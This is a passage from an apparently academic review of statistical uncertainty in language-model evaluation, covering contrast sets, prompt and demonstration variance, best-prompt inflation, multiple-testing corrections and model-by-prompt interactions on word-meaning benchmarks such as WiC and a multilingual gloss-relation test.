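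In support, they cite *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), among other works. A contrast set consists of items that are close to each other but may have different correct answers, such as the sentence in which Ali gives inspiration and the one in which Ali gives a pen. A model passes only if it gets every item in the set right. This standard is stricter than accuracy, because a model that labels every sentence idiomatic has an accuracy of 50% on such pairs but passes none of them. With the one-shot prompt, Llama correctly labeled 43 of the 49 idiomatic sentences but only 14 of the 49 literal ones. If each idiomatic sentence had one literal partner, Llama could have passed at most 14 of the 49 pairs.

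A thousand random sentences from Turkish newspapers might contain very few such contrasts, so a model could score well by learning which verbs usually form idioms. For this question, 98 matched sentences can be more informative than a much larger random sample.

Small test sets can still show large effects. Llama identified 0 idioms without examples and 43 with them, a difference that chance cannot explain. With the few-shot prompt, GPT-OSS wrongly labelled 12 of the literal sentences as idiomatic and Qwen only one, a difference that is also unlikely to be due to chance. If the sentences are independent, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.004 for this second difference, however much the two models' errors overlap.

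The evidence that GPT-OSS is better than Qwen at finding idioms is less clear. In the same setting, GPT-OSS found 42 and Qwen found 35. If GPT-OSS found every idiom that Qwen did, the exact p-value is 0.016. If the two models never missed the same idiom, it is 0.19. Publishing both models' answers to each sentence would let readers calculate the actual p-value at no cost.

A small test set is least suited to showing that two models are equally good, because a test with low power often finds no significant difference between unequal models. To support a claim of equality, researchers must choose a margin and show that the true gap is probably smaller. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) estimates that a margin of 2 points typically requires 2,164 items for MMLU and 749 for the harder GPQA, where the models' answers changed less often. By either figure, 147 sentences are far too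 few to show that GPT-OSS and Qwen are equally accurate.

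## Uncertainty from the choice of examples and prompts

Two laboratories could test the same model on the same WiC items and get different few-shot scores because they used different demonstrations, a different order or a different template. The standard error described so far does not include this variation because it covers only the choice of test items.

### The parts of the variance

Suppose that a researcher could have used any of several demonstration sets and templates, all equally suitable, and wants to know the model's average accuracy over all of them. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimates the uncertainty of such averages with generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. Adapted to few-shot prompts, with n items, s demonstration sets and t templates in every combination, the variance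 of the score is

Var(score) = V_I/n + V_S/s + V_T/t + V_ST/(st) + V_IS/(ns) + V_IT/(nt) + V_E/(nst)

| Variance | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| V_I | Some items are harder than others |
| V_S | Some demonstration sets, including the order of their examples, give higher scores |
| V_T | Some templates give higher scores |
| V_ST | A demonstration set works better in one template than in another |
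| V_IS and V_IT | A set or template helps with some items and hurts with others |
| V_E | Everything else, including changes between reruns |

Adding test items shrinks the terms that contain n, which add up to p(1 − p)/n when the test uses one demonstration set and one template. The other three terms don't change. A zero-shot score has no demonstration terms, but it still depends on the template.

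Suppose a model's average accuracy is 85%, and its scores have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between demonstration sets and another 2 between templates, with no interaction. If the model is tested with one demonstration set and one template, the true standard error is 4.1 points for 147 items, 3.0 for 1,400 items and 2.8 for an unlimited number. The usual formula gives 2.9, 1.0 and 0. A 95% interval based on that formula would contain the model's average accuracy 84% of the time with 147 items, but only 47% of the time with 1,400, because the interval narrows around the score for one prompt.

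Messing found the same pattern in simulations based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare replies from two models. When one language model judged the replies with one prompt, the usual interval worked reasonably well with 100 comparisons but contained the true value only 78% of the time with 2,000. Part of that error came from the choice of judge, and a WiC test does not need a judge because its answers are fixed.

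A study with one fixed set of demonstrations cannot estimate V_S because it has no results from other sets to compare. Karakaş and Şimşek attribute the biases they found with one-shot prompts to differences between model families. But they give only one result for each model and kind of prompt, so another pair of Turkish examples might have produced different biases.

Templates don't always matter much. On MMLU, Messing found accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% with four templates, and prompt wording explained 2.7% of the variance in an average over those templates and 200 questions. A fifth template left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which led to many cut-off replies. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised prompt wording's share of the variance to 70%. The size of V_T therefore depends heavily on which templates the researcher accepts.

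According to Messing, *Brittlebench* (2026) attributes nearly half of the variance in performance to prompt changes that preserve meaning. This is consistent with the 2.7% because each item in *Brittlebench* has its own set of altered prompts. The figure therefore describes variation in answers to individual items, much of which averages out over a long test. It also includes some variation between reruns.

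### Repeated draws of demonstrations

Estimating V_S requires several sets of examples. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* drew ten sets and scored each on the same test items, using five small instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The task was sentence inference, not word meaning, and the models answered without reasoning first.

The paper gives a 95% margin for the average over the ten draws, which is narrower than the spread of the draws themselves. The margin equals 2.26 × SD/√10, so the standard deviation (SD) between draws is about 1.4 times as large. The table shows the average accuracy for each model's best few-shot prompt, with the standard deviation between draws in brackets, both in percentage points:

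| Model | QNLI | MNLI | SciTail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.7 (2.7) | 50.4 (4.3) | 61.4 (5.7) |
| Phi-4-mini | 82.0 (1.0) | 80.7 (0.7) | 74.6 (3.6) |
| Mistral 7B | 84.1 (1.1) | 72.2 (1.7) | 72.8 (3.5) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3 (1.4) | 68.9 (2.0) | 87.1 (1.3) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 89.6 (0.2) | 80.9 (0.7) | 86.4 (1.4) |

The choice of examples hardly affected Gemma's score on QNLI, a test of whether a sentence answers a question. On SciTail, which uses statements from school science, a single draw of examples could easily have put Mistral's score 4 points above or below its average. The study did not vary the order of the examples separately, so these figures combine the effects of choice and order.

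Older batch calibration experiments by Zhou and colleagues tested word meaning on WiC, using five draws of examples. Without calibration, the standard deviations were only 0.6 points for the smaller PaLM 2 model and 1.9 for the larger one. But both models scored close to 50%, as a strongly biased model does whatever examples it is given. After batch calibration, the standard deviations were 2.1 and 8.6 points, respectively.

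Five draws are too few to measure such a large spread precisely. The larger model's average of 64.8% has a 95% margin of about ±11 points. If its scores follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 5 to 25 points.

### The order of the examples

In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) showed that changing only the order of the examples in a prompt could greatly change the accuracy of early base models. They tested the same four labelled film reviews in all 24 possible orders. Some GPT-2 and GPT-3 models scored above 85% with one order and close to 50%, the chance level, with another.

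The best order of examples also varied between models. One order gave an accuracy of 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 but only 51.6% with the 0.8-billion-parameter version. With most of the bad orders, the model predicted one label far too often. Calibration greatly raised accuracy, but the results still varied widely between orders.

Order effects are smaller in newer models. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models, including GPT-5 Nano, with ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. On average, the standard deviation was 2.0 points between orders of the same examples and 2.3 points between different sets. For GPT-5 Nano, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

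Some of this variation comes from having only 500 test items. If two orders were equally good in the long run but gave different results (one right, one wrong) on 10% of items, their scores on 500 items would still vary with a standard deviation of about 1 point each. The V_IS term in the formula represents this variation, which shrinks as the test grows.

The effect of example order can also depend on which examples the prompt contains. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, varied the order of examples in two-shot prompts for classifying film reviews. With everything else fixed at one random setting, order changed the F1 of Flan-T5, a small Google model, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points. Averaged over 20 different settings, the standard deviation was only 0.9 points. For Zephyr 7B, fixing everything else made the choice of examples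 look less important than it was, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points instead of 0.7.

Pecher and colleagues conclude that the order of examples is not consistently important, but tends to matter more when there are more classes. This may be why their results differ from those of Li and colleagues, whose classification tasks all had at least four classes. Neither study tested word meaning, but if the number of classes does explain the difference, order may matter less for WiC, which has two answers, than for relation prediction, which has five.

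### How picking the best prompt inflates a score

Suppose that a model would score exactly 80% with each of twenty templates if the supply of test items were unlimited. On a real test, each measured score has an error, with a standard error of 2 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the twenty scores will be about 83.7% on average, although that template is no better than the others. Messing gives the general formula for K prompts:

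expected inflation = E[max(Z₁, ..., Z_K)] × σ

Each Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and σ is the standard error of one score. The expected maximum of twenty draws is 1.87, so when σ is 2 points, the inflation is 1.87 × 2 ≈ 3.7 points.

Researchers usually test all the templates on the same items, as Meconi and colleagues did with their twenty WSD templates. If the items happen to be easy, every score rises together, which does not affect which template wins. When the errors have a correlation of ρ, the inflation shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For example, 400 items at 80% accuracy give a standard error of 2 points, and if any two templates lead to different results on 8% of the items, ρ is 0.75 and the inflation is halved:

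| Templates tried | Inflation with independent errors | Inflation with ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 2.5 points |

If some templates really are better, only part of the winner's lead is luck, but the score alone does not reveal how much.

The same problem affects the sentence-inference results in *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?*. For each model and dataset, the researchers tried eight few-shot prompts, which differed in the number of examples or the label of a single example, and reported the one with the highest F1 on the test items. For Mistral on SciTail, F1 was 0.725 without examples and 0.728 with the best few-shot prompt. Picking the best of eight equally good prompts could have added up to about 0.016 by luck, so the 0.003 gain is no evidence that examples helped. Phi-4-mini's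 improvement on the same test, from 0.412 to 0.745, is far too large to explain this way.

### Choosing prompts on separate data

Researchers can avoid this inflation by choosing the prompt on a development set and measuring its score on different test items, since luck on the first set should not carry over to the second.

Li and colleagues used this method to choose among 128 orders of examples. On classification tasks, the order with the best development score reached about 99% of the accuracy of the order that did best on the test items. A development set of about 250 items was enough. However, the best order for one set of mathematics problems did no better on another set than an average order, so researchers may need to repeat the search for each task.

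Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that a result is not few-shot if the prompt was chosen with a larger labelled development set. If a researcher uses hundreds of labelled items to choose a prompt with five examples, the method has used hundreds of labels, not five. Perez et al. call this tuned few-shot learning and say that a fair comparison would be with a model trained on all of those labels. In true few-shot learning, the researcher must choose the prompt using only the few examples that go into it.

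Perez and colleagues compared prompts chosen using only five labelled examples with the best prompts available. They tested nine models from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families on 41 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. They chose among the candidates by checking how well the model predicted one example when the other four were in the prompt. The chosen prompts scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones and beat the average prompt only about 56% of the time. Part of the gap may be due to chance, if the researchers picked and scored the best prompts on the same items.

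The argument applies strongly to claims that a model can learn a task from a few examples, or that prompting needs less data than training. It matters less for tests of what a model already knows about words. Choosing one of twenty templates conveys at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information from the labels, far too little to teach a model the senses of hundreds of words. A large search over demonstrations is riskier, because the selected examples might contain information about the tested words. In either case, researchers should report how many labelled items the search used.

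### Testing many differences at once

A researcher who compares many prompts will probably find some statistically significant differences by chance. If none of the differences is real, 15 independent tests at the 5% level have a 54% chance of giving at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁵).

The three most common corrections set stricter limits for the p-values. Suppose that four comparisons between templates give p-values of 0.005, 0.015, 0.030 and 0.200:

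| p-value | Bonferroni limit | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 0.015 | 0.0125 | 0.0167 | 0.0250 |
| 0.030 | 0.0125 | 0.0250 | 0.0375 |
| 0.200 | 0.0125 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |
| Significant results | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests. Holm's method goes through the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with 0.05 divided by the number of tests still left, and stops at the first one above its limit. Both keep the chance of any false positive at or below 5%, and Holm's method always finds at least as many significant results as Bonferroni. The Benjamini–Hochberg method also ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, but each one's limit is 0.05 times its rank, divided by the total number of tests. The largest p-value within its limit counts as significant,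 along with all smaller ones. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the significant results at or below 5% if the tests are independent or related in certain ways. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search for promising prompts, while Holm's method is safer when a single false positive would be a serious problem.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* compares zero-shot prompts with the best few-shot prompts in 15 tests. Eleven of the p-values are 0.005, and the others are 0.007, 0.010, 0.300 and 0.900. They appear to be uncorrected. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.0033, so none of the differences would be significant after Bonferroni or Holm correction, but 13 would be after Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

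This large difference is partly due to an approximation. When all ten draws favour the same prompt, the exact version of the researchers' test gives p = 2/2¹⁰, or about 0.002, while the usual approximation gives 0.005. With the exact value, 11 results remain significant after the Bonferroni correction and 13 after the Holm correction.

A correction also has to count every comparison the researchers could have reported. They chose the best of eight prompts for each of the 15 tests, so there were 120 possible comparisons. The Bonferroni threshold for 120 comparisons is about 0.0004, and this test cannot produce a p-value that low with only ten draws. Choosing the prompts on separate data would have reduced the number of comparisons to 15.

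### A design for a small laboratory

A small laboratory could measure these sources of uncertainty on WiC with the following design:

| Part of the design | Amount |
|---|---|
| Development items, for checking the templates and choosing the number of examples | 250 |
| Test items, half of each kind | 300 |
| Templates | 6 |
| Demonstration sets, each with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" and in random order | 10 |
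| Few-shot answers per model | 300 × 6 × 10 = 18,000 |
| Zero-shot answers per model | 300 × 6 = 1,800 |

The demonstrations should not contain any word from the test items. The numbers of items and draws are realistic. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) used ten random seeds with 300 test items each for most experiments on open models, and five seeds with 200 items each for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is available only through Google.

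The number of templates follows advice from *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial that uses simulated ratings of learners' English. In its example, four prompts gave an estimated variance of 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996, which is too wide to be useful. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm before the test that they are equivalent.

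Kishore's example also shows why, with a limited number of runs, it is better to vary the prompt than to repeat it. On a scale where 1 is perfect reliability, one rating from one prompt and one model scored 0.74. Running that prompt five times raised the score to 0.78, while running four different prompts once each raised it to 0.84.

Under the same assumptions as in the earlier example (85% accuracy and standard deviations of 2 points), the full design would have a standard error of at most 2.3 points, mostly because it has only 300 items. A laboratory that cannot collect 18,000 answers could instead divide the 1,400 WiC test items among ten prompt settings, each with its own template and demonstrations. This requires no more answers than an ordinary run but lowers the standard error from 3.0 to 1.3 points. However, each setting gets only 140 items, and no two settings share items, so the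 design measures the average well but the differences between settings poorly.

The results should include the hits, false alarms and invalid replies for each of the 60 few-shot settings and six zero-shot ones, as well as the average and the standard deviations between draws and between templates. An average accuracy of 75% could mean that all ten demonstration sets gave about 75%, or that nine gave 80% and one gave 30%. In the second case, the counts would show whether the model gave many invalid replies with that set or reversed the two labels.

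## Comparing models across prompt settings

Cao and colleagues tested seventeen models on word relations. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest with a zero-shot prompt but came fourth when the prompt included five examples. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, scored highest with the five-example prompt. This is a model-by-prompt interaction, in which changing the prompt setting affects one model's score more than another's.

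### Measuring the interaction

The interaction is the difference between two models' gains. Here it is for Luna and Qwen3.5 27B, an open model from Alibaba:

| | Zero-shot F1 | Five-example F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.48 | 0.33 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.33 | 0.46 | +0.13 |
| Qwen's lead over Luna | −0.15 | +0.13 | +0.28 |

The interaction is 0.13 − (−0.15) = 0.28. It equals the change in Qwen's lead, so

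lead with examples = lead without examples + interaction

The leader changes only if the interaction favors the trailing model and is larger than the original lead. Qwen also gained more than Gemma 4 31B, which went from 0.44 to 0.47. The interaction was 0.10, but Gemma had started 0.11 ahead, so it kept a lead of 0.01.

An interaction combines four scores, each with its own error. If the errors are independent and about equal, the interaction's standard error is twice that of a single score, and detecting it takes about twice as many items as detecting a gap of the same size between two models. The apparent rank reversal in the Turkish idiom test was an interaction of 7 sentences out of 147, which could easily be due to chance.

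The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose that examples raise one model from 50% to 60% and another from 90% to 95%. The weaker model gains more in percentage points, but the stronger one gains more in log odds (0.75 compared with 0.41). If examples change which model scores higher, they do so on both scales, because a higher accuracy always means higher log odds. Such a reversal is therefore better evidence of an interaction than a difference between two gains.

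### Seventeen models on pairs of glosses

In Cao and colleagues' test, a model must name the relation between two glosses correctly in both orders. Each gloss could be in English, Greek, Romanian, Turkish or Japanese, which gives 25 ordered language pairs. The overall score is the average F1 for three relations, itself averaged over the language pairs. These are the results for seven of the models, without examples and then with five:

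| Model | Overall | Antonymy | Hypernymy | Holonymy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.48 → 0.33 | 0.72 → 0.46 | 0.72 → 0.51 | 0.01 → 0.01 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.44 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.67 | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.04 → 0.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.43 → 0.41 | 0.44 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.54 | 0.18 → 0.20 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.39 → 0.28 | 0.57 → 0.41 | 0.60 → 0.39 | 0.01 → 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 0.35 → 0.29 | 0.55 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.38 | 0.01 → 0.06 |
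| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.33 → 0.46 | 0.36 → 0.54 | 0.60 → 0.66 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
| Marco-Mini 17B | 0.03 → 0.18 | 0.09 → 0.29 | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.01 |

Eight of the seventeen models improved significantly overall. Six of those eight had scored 0.10 or less without examples, and the other two were Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 27B. No model reached 0.5 in either setting.

Examples have lowered the scores of other models too. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports that, on a classification task, Llama 3.3 70B had an F1 of 0.91 with no examples, 0.64 with two and about 0.78 with five or eight. An interaction measured with two examples may therefore differ from one measured with five.

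The same paper suggests that examples may disrupt mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Two such models, Qwen3.5 35B and 122B, scored lower on the gloss test with examples, while the 27B version, which uses its whole network, scored higher. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Marco-Mini is also a mixture-of-experts model and its score rose, while the score of Llama 3.3 70B, which is not one, fell.

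### Failures of format, direction and part-whole relations

Low scores in the gloss test had several causes. One was that some models failed to answer with a digit from 1 to 5. Marco-Mini gave a valid answer 68% of the time without examples and always with them. Gemma 4 12B did so only 19% of the time without examples and 22% with them. Since a correct pair needs two valid answers, Gemma could have gotten at most 22% of its pairs right, regardless of its knowledge of word meaning.

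Learning the format did not always help much. With examples, Marco-Nano's answers were all valid, but 92% of them were "hyponym", and its score rose only to 0.05. EuroMoE, a small European model, gave valid answers in both settings, but 99% of its answers with examples were "antonym".

Other errors concern the direction of a relation. The table shows the average outcomes for all seventeen models, without examples and then with five:

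| Relation | Both answers right | One right | Consistent but wrong | Neither right nor consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 50% → 73% | 21% → 15% | 1% → 1% | 28% → 11% |
| Hypernymy | 22% → 18% | 39% → 44% | 13% → 17% | 27% → 21% |
| Holonymy | 3% → 4% | 18% → 26% | 27% → 24% | 52% → 46% |

When a model got only one of the two answers right for a hypernymy pair, it usually gave the same label in both orders (68% of the time without examples and 74% with them). Cao and colleagues suggest that models have limited knowledge of direction and treat hypernymy as if it were symmetric.

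A preference for one label would produce the same pattern. A model that always answered "hyponym" would get exactly one answer right for every hypernymy pair. Because every pair appears in both orders, "hypernym" and "hyponym" are each correct 38% of the time, but some models used them very unequally:

| Model | "Hypernym" and "hyponym", zero-shot | "Hypernym" and "hyponym", five examples |
|---|---|---|
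| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% and 40% | 23% and 58% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 43% and 45% | 15% and 56% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 35% and 39% | 27% and 49% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31% and 51% | 35% and 46% |

A model must answer "hypernym" once for each hypernymy pair it gets right. With five examples, Luna gave so few "hypernym" answers that it could have got at most about 61% of the hypernymy pairs right, and Qwen3.5 35B at most about 39%. These two models' overall scores also fell the most, so part of their loss may be due to a change in response bias. Researchers could test this by reassigning the digits, so that 2 no longer stands for "hyponym", and checking whether the preference follows the digit or the label.

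Part-whole relations were difficult in both settings. "Holonym" and "meronym" are each the correct answer about 11% of the time, but Luna almost never answered "holonym" and answered "meronym" only 2% or 3% of the time. When models gave consistent but wrong answers to a holonymy pair, they most often chose "hypernym", as if a tree were a broader category that included branches.

Unfamiliar terms do not seem to be the cause. In a preliminary test with only one model, Gemma 4 26B, Cao and colleagues replaced "holonym" with "a whole that contains Sense A as a part" and reworded the other labels in the same way. Accuracy hardly changed (0.434 with the technical terms and 0.437 without).

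### How far the gloss results generalize

Cao and colleagues used the same five examples throughout, translated to match the languages of the test item, so every few-shot score depends on this one set. If these examples happened to make Luna answer "hyponym" more often, another five might not, and the leading model might not change between the zero-shot and few-shot settings.

Antonymy has a third of the weight in the overall score but only 78 of the 3,069 pairs. With 78 pairs, a recall of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±11 points. Gemma 4 31B's overall gain comes entirely from antonymy, since its small gain on holonymy only cancels its small loss on hypernymy. More than half of Luna's fall also comes from antonymy. The rest does not depend on so few pairs, because Luna's F1 for hypernymy fell by 0.21 on 2,332 pairs. Luna also led Gemma narrowly on hypernymy without examples and was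 well behind with them, so the change of leader does not depend on the antonyms.

The significance tests need careful interpretation. For each relation, the researchers compared a model's 25 scores in one setting with its 25 scores in the other, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. The test assumes that the differences are independent, but all 25 come from the same pairs of senses and the same five examples, only in different languages. Their pairwise correlation is unknown, but if it were 0.8, the 25 differences would contain about as much information as 25 / (1 + 24 × 0.8) ≈ 1.2 independent ones.

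The researchers ran 1,436 tests and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that remains valid when tests depend on each other. The correction accounts for the number of tests but not for the dependence among the 25 scores within each test.

A significant gain means that examples helped fairly consistently across these five languages. This is good evidence that the result was not specific to the English glosses, but much weaker evidence about other senses and no evidence about other sets of examples. About 94% of the pairs are nouns, and all the models ran with reasoning off, so the ranking may also differ for verbs or when the models reason first.

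### Stable rankings and close rivals

*SemBench* (Zubillaga, Perez and colleagues, 2026) presents a more reassuring picture of rankings. The test needs only a dictionary and a sentence encoder, a program that measures how similar two texts are in meaning. A model receives one definition of a word and writes a sentence that uses the word in that sense. It then receives only the sentence and writes a definition of the word. The answer counts as correct if the new definition scores as more similar to the original than to the definition of another sense of the same word. For the table sense of "leaf", a model might write "We raised the leaf to seat two more guests" and then have to define "leaf" from that sentence alone. A second version starts from a sentence in the dictionary.

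Twelve open models scored between 67.0% and 93.9% on SemBench in English with five examples in the prompt, and between 57.4% and 70.6% on WiC. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.93, where 1 means the same order. Without examples, the correlations with WiC were somewhat lower but still high, and the drop was largest for the version in which the model writes its own sentence. These correlations do not compare the zero-shot ranking with the few-shot one, so they do not rule out an interaction between model and prompt.

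The two tests also use the same encoder and the same definition-writing task, which may account for some of the agreement. For WiC, Zubillaga and colleagues had the model define the word in each sentence, rather than asking it whether the meanings were the same. They counted the answer as "same" if the encoder gave the two definitions a similarity above 0.5.

A correlation of 0.93 also leaves room for disagreement about the best models:

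| Model | SemBench | Rank | WiC | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 93.9% | 1 | 70.61% | 1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 2 | 68.11% | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.1% | 3 | 68.69% | 2 |
| Latxa 70B | 92.7% | 4 | 68.65% | 3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.9% | 5 | 68.25% | 4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.7% | 11 | 60.16% | 11 |
| Llama 2 7B | 67.0% | 12 | 57.36% | 12 |

For n models whose ranks differ by d on the two tests, Spearman's correlation is

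ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The squared rank differences for all twelve models add up to 20, so ρ = 1 − 120/1,716 = 0.93. If the tests had agreed on the ranks of the bottom eight models but put the top four in reverse order, the sum would also have been 20. The correlation is high mainly because both tests easily separate models such as Llama 2 7B from the leaders.

Zubillaga and colleagues conclude that 250 items are enough for interpretable results, since the correlation with WiC was already above 0.9. This is reasonable for sorting a mixed group of models. Separating Llama 2 7B from Qwen3 32B with 80% power takes only about 30 items. But Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 14B are 0.7 points apart, and separating them with the same power takes about 8,000 items if exactly one of them is right on 5% of items.

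Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, took the results of hundreds of models on large tests, selected small subsets of the items, and checked how often a subset put two models in the same order as the whole test. For each subset size, they found the smallest gap in accuracy at which the two orders matched at least 80% of the time. With ten random items from MMLU, the gap had to be at least 20 points. With about 250 items, a gap of around 2 points was enough on the larger tests.

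For the same gap in scores, getting a significant result 80% of the time takes about 11 times as many items as getting the order right 80% of the time. Similar models often have very close scores. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, about half of all pairs were within 5 points of each other on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 21% were within 2 points.

Rank correlation does not show how far apart two models' scores must be for a test to rank them reliably. In one comparison by Yauney and colleagues, subsets of two different tests had rank correlations of 0.73 and 0.43 with the full tests, but with both subsets, models had to be 6 points apart to be ranked reliably.

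Changing the prompt can reorder models that have similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German test of models for public administration, three versions of the prompt changed a typical model's overall score by 0.034, while the best and worst of the 15 models were 0.242 apart. Strong models outscored weak ones with every prompt, but a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move a model several places in the middle of the table. Scores can be just as close at the top when a test is easy. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of recent models that both got at least 171 of 180 questions right and differed by a single answer.

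### Four rules for comparing models

If a ranking depends on the prompt, researchers need a rule for choosing the prompts. The common rules answer different questions:

| Rule | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| One common prompt | Which model does better with this prompt? |
| The best prompt for each model | Which model can do better after someone has tuned its prompt? |
| An average over many prompts | Which model does better with a typical prompt of this kind? |
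| Results for every setting | Does the better model depend on the prompt? |

Magnini, Zanoli and colleagues (2025), in *Evalita-LLM*, provide data on which the rules disagree. Their Italian test collection includes a version of WiC, but the results below are for textual entailment, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They tried six templates on six anonymous models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of two of the models on 400 items:

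| Template | LLM-1, zero-shot | LLM-4, zero-shot | LLM-1, few-shot | LLM-4, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 55.0% | 64.5% | 57.3% | 73.8% |
| Question with lettered options | 70.3% | 49.3% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| Best of six templates | 70.3% | 64.5% | 61.3% | 74.3% |
| Average of six templates | 59.3% | 58.7% | 55.8% | 69.4% |

Without examples, LLM-4 scores higher with the plain question, while LLM-1 scores higher with lettered options and when each model uses its best template. Their averages across templates are almost equal. With examples, LLM-4 scores higher in every one of these comparisons. The interaction between model and examples also depends on the template. It is 7 points with the plain question and nearly 31 with lettered options.

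Using one common prompt gives every model the same information and prevents anyone from favouring a model by working harder on its prompt. It also suits studies of how models respond to a particular question, such as Hayashi's comparison of "identical" with "related". But the same prompt can suit one model better than another. LLM-1 scored exactly 55.0% with three of the six zero-shot templates, which is what a program would score by always answering that the second sentence follows. It may have given the same answer every time. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) found that replacing a fixed prompt with more structured ones changed the rankings on five of seven tests.

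In *Optimization before Evaluation*, Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026) argue for tuning the prompt separately for each model, because companies do this before they use a model. They tuned the instructions for five models from 2024 on eight tasks, using GPT-4o to suggest improvements. On a set of school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter model rose to first place. The average Kendall correlation between the rankings before and after tuning was 0.23, which means that nearly four of the ten pairs of models changed order on average. Sadjoli and colleagues did not repeat the tuning, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

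Newer models also respond differently to prompt optimization. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scored lower than Luna and Muse before optimization and higher than both afterward. The experiments covered eight models and 141 optimization runs.

The best argument for tuning prompts in a test of word knowledge is that it gives each model a fair chance to understand the question. A model that fails even with its best prompt is more likely to lack the knowledge than one that fails with a prompt written for another model. But the comparison is fair only if every model gets the same amount of tuning, and researchers must score the chosen prompts on new items so that luck does not inflate the results. *One prompt is not enough* (2026), a study of models that turn texts into lists of numbers, found that giving one model its best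 prompt while the others kept their defaults noticeably changed its place in the ranking.

Averaging a model's scores over many prompts makes the result depend less on the wording of any one prompt. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend this average to developers who want to know how robust a model is, and the score on the best prompt to people building a single application. These two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first place with best-prompt scores of 0.74, but their averages were only 0.17 and 0.15.

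A model's average score depends on which prompts the researcher includes. If half of the templates are so confusing that no one would use them, the average mostly measures how well a model handles confusing templates. Averaging over zero-shot and few-shot prompts is also unwise. Luna and Qwen3.5 27B would then score 0.405 and 0.395 on the gloss test, which would hide the large interaction between model and prompt type.

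Mizrahi and colleagues also propose a combined score, the best result multiplied by 1 minus the gap between the best and the average. For Falcon on the rhyming task, this is 0.74 × (1 − 0.57) = 0.32. The score is high only for models that are both strong and consistent, so it may be useful for choosing a general chatbot. It is less useful for studying what a model knows, because a model that gets 32% right with every prompt would also score 0.32.

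Reporting every setting is the only one of these rules that reveals an interaction, and readers can calculate the results of the other three rules from a full table. Cao and colleagues reported both of their settings, so readers can see that Luna's score fell. However, this rule does not produce a single winner, readers can pick whichever column suits them, and more comparisons mean more false positives. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing the main comparison before they see any results and publishing the other settings beside it. The main comparison should probably use equally tuned prompts for a claim about what models know, while an average over untuned prompts is more suitable for a claim about how models answer people's ordinary questions.

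### Prompted models and trained classifiers

Researchers often compare prompted models with a smaller classifier that they have trained for the task. Cao and colleagues trained one on numerical representations of the glosses from multilingual-E5-large, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers. They trained it on about two-thirds of the pairs at a time and tested it on the rest. No sense appeared in both parts, and the classifier saw each training pair in only one order. The table shows its F1 and how many of the seventeen language models were significantly better:

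| Relation | Classifier's F1 | Models ahead, zero-shot | Models ahead, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 0.24 | 7 | 12 |
| Hypernymy | 0.49 | 5 | 2 |
| Holonymy | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| Overall | 0.35 | 1 | 2 |

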